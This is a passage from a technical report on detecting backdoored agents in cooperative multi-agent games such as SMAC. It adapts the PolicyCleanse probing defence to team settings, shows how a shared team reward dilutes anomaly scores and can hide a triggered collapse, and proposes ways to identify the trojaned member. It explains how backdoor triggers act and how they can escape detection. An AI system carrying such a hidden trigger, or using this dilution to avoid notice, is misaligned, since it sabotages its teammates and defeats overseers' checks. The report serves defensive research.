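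Yu and colleagues left PolicyCleanse out of their comparison too. No 2025 or 2026 study found for this report tests PolicyCleanse, or any other defence based on a probing policy, against a movement trigger in a team game. The unnamed defences in the journal version of Chen, Qiu and Zhang's work could be an exception.

### How a shared reward hides a collapse

No source describes a probing policy for team games, so the design below is a deduction. In the simplest version, the policy controls one enemy unit, and its reward is the team's reward with the sign reversed. In SMAC the defender has little choice about which reward to reverse, because the game rewards the team as a whole. Pursuit also records each agent's own reward, and the team's reward is the average of these.

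Suppose a team has five members, and each normally earns 20 points during the observing phase, with a scaled median absolute deviation of 2. The trigger makes one member earn 8 instead. Judged on its own reward, this member has an anomaly index of 12 ÷ 2 = 6, well above PolicyCleanse's threshold of 4. But the team's average falls only from 20 to 17.6.

How unusual that is depends on how much the average normally varies. If the members' rewards vary independently, the spread of the average is 2 ÷ √5, or about 0.89, and the index is 2.7. If all members have good and bad games together, the spread stays at 2 and the index is only 1.2. In general, for a team of n members in which one loses d points and each has a spread of σ,

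$$\text{index} = \frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{n}} \;\text{ (independent rewards)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \text{index} = \frac{d}{\sigma n} \;\text{ (rewards that vary together)}$$

A backdoor like BLAST partly cancels this dilution because it also harms the teammates. The next table adds a loss of 6 points for each of the four clean teammates. In the last row, their losses begin only after 30 of the 50 observing steps, so each loses 2.4 points before the test ends.

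| What happens after the trigger | Fall in the team's average | Index, independent rewards | Index, rewards that vary together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the trojaned member does badly | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Teammates do badly from the start | 7.2 | 8.0 | 3.6 |
| Teammates do badly after 30 steps | 4.3 | 4.8 | 2.2 |

The defender would therefore do better to run each test to the end of the game and record wins and individual rewards where the environment provides them. Running the tests longer takes more computing time and gives a probing unit's early interference more time to affect the result, which could cause false alarms.

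The observing phase also needs to change. In a two-player game, the probing policy can stand still during this phase. In SMAC, even a badly sabotaged team might win if every enemy unit stood still. If only the probing unit did, the team would face one fewer active opponent, which could hide part of the collapse. A defender could instead return the probing unit to its normal script once it has performed the trigger, as Fang and colleagues do with their enemy unit.

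If the trigger comes from a teammate, the probing policy must control a member of the team. It could then earn a high reward by sabotaging the team, as the clean teams' losses in Chen, Qiu and Zhang's experiment show. The defender could stop the sabotage by returning that member to its usual policy after the performing phase. Clean teammates could then recover, at least if the battle was not already lost, while trojaned ones should keep failing. The defender would need to repeat the test for each role, since a marine may be unable to set off a backdoor that a medivac can.

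### Searching for a trigger that the agent may not see

In a team game, the probing policy can perform the right movements and still fail because the trojaned member is looking at another part of the map. Its chance of success is

$$P(\text{collapse}) = P(\text{seen}) \times P(\text{collapse} \mid \text{seen})$$

For example, if the trojaned member sees the movements in 5% of games and collapses in 60% of those, the policy succeeds in 3% of games. The policy receives the same reward of −1000 whether the movements were wrong or the trojaned member didn't see them, so it learns slowly and may abandon movements that work.

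PolicyCleanse already assumes access to the agents' observations, so the defender can check which agents saw the probing unit. The defender could give the probing policy a small extra reward for each step its unit is in view, or start the games from saved positions in which the unit is already close to the member under test. In SMAC, the unit must also survive long enough to finish probing, which is hard because a competent team concentrates its fire on nearby enemies.

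A unit's movements may be easier to search than a humanoid's. If a unit can move in four directions or stand still, there are only 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences of five steps. Trying each from 100 positions would take 312,500 games. Position could be harder to search, because BLAST's trigger requires the enemy unit to stay within a narrow range of positions relative to the trojaned unit at every step. Fang and colleagues do not measure how often a near miss also activates the backdoor, so it is unclear how finely a defender would have to search.

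### Which member is trojaned

A defender cannot tell from a team's collapse which member is trojaned. The clean units in BLAST also behave oddly, and the trojaned unit survived longest in the recorded games, so a defender who suspected the first unit to fail would blame a clean one.

A defender with clean policies for the same roles could look for the trojaned agent by replacing some team members and repeating the pseudo-trigger. If only one agent is trojaned, the team should recover whenever that agent is among those replaced. Replacing about half of the remaining suspects each time would identify it in at most three rounds for a team of five or eight, if each result is clear. Clean policies may be available in one situation that Fang and colleagues describe, where one participant in a shared system retrains a clean model and deploys it as a hidden traitor.

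This method fails if most of the team is trojaned, as in Chen, Qiu and Zhang's attack, because replacing one member leaves the other backdoors active. The defender would then have to test each suspect separately in an otherwise clean team.

A defender without clean policies could look for the backdoored agent by erasing the agents' memories one at a time. The SMAC agents in both attack studies run on recurrent networks, which have a memory. The defender could save the game just after a pseudo-trigger, erase one member's memory and let the game continue, then return to the saved point and do the same for each of the others. If the team recovers only when one particular member's memory is erased, that member probably has the backdoor. Fang and colleagues already restore both the simulator and the agents' memories to an earlier step while training their attack, so this is feasible in their environments.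 Erasing a clean member's memory could also harm its play, so the defender would need to run the same test in games without the pseudo-trigger for comparison.
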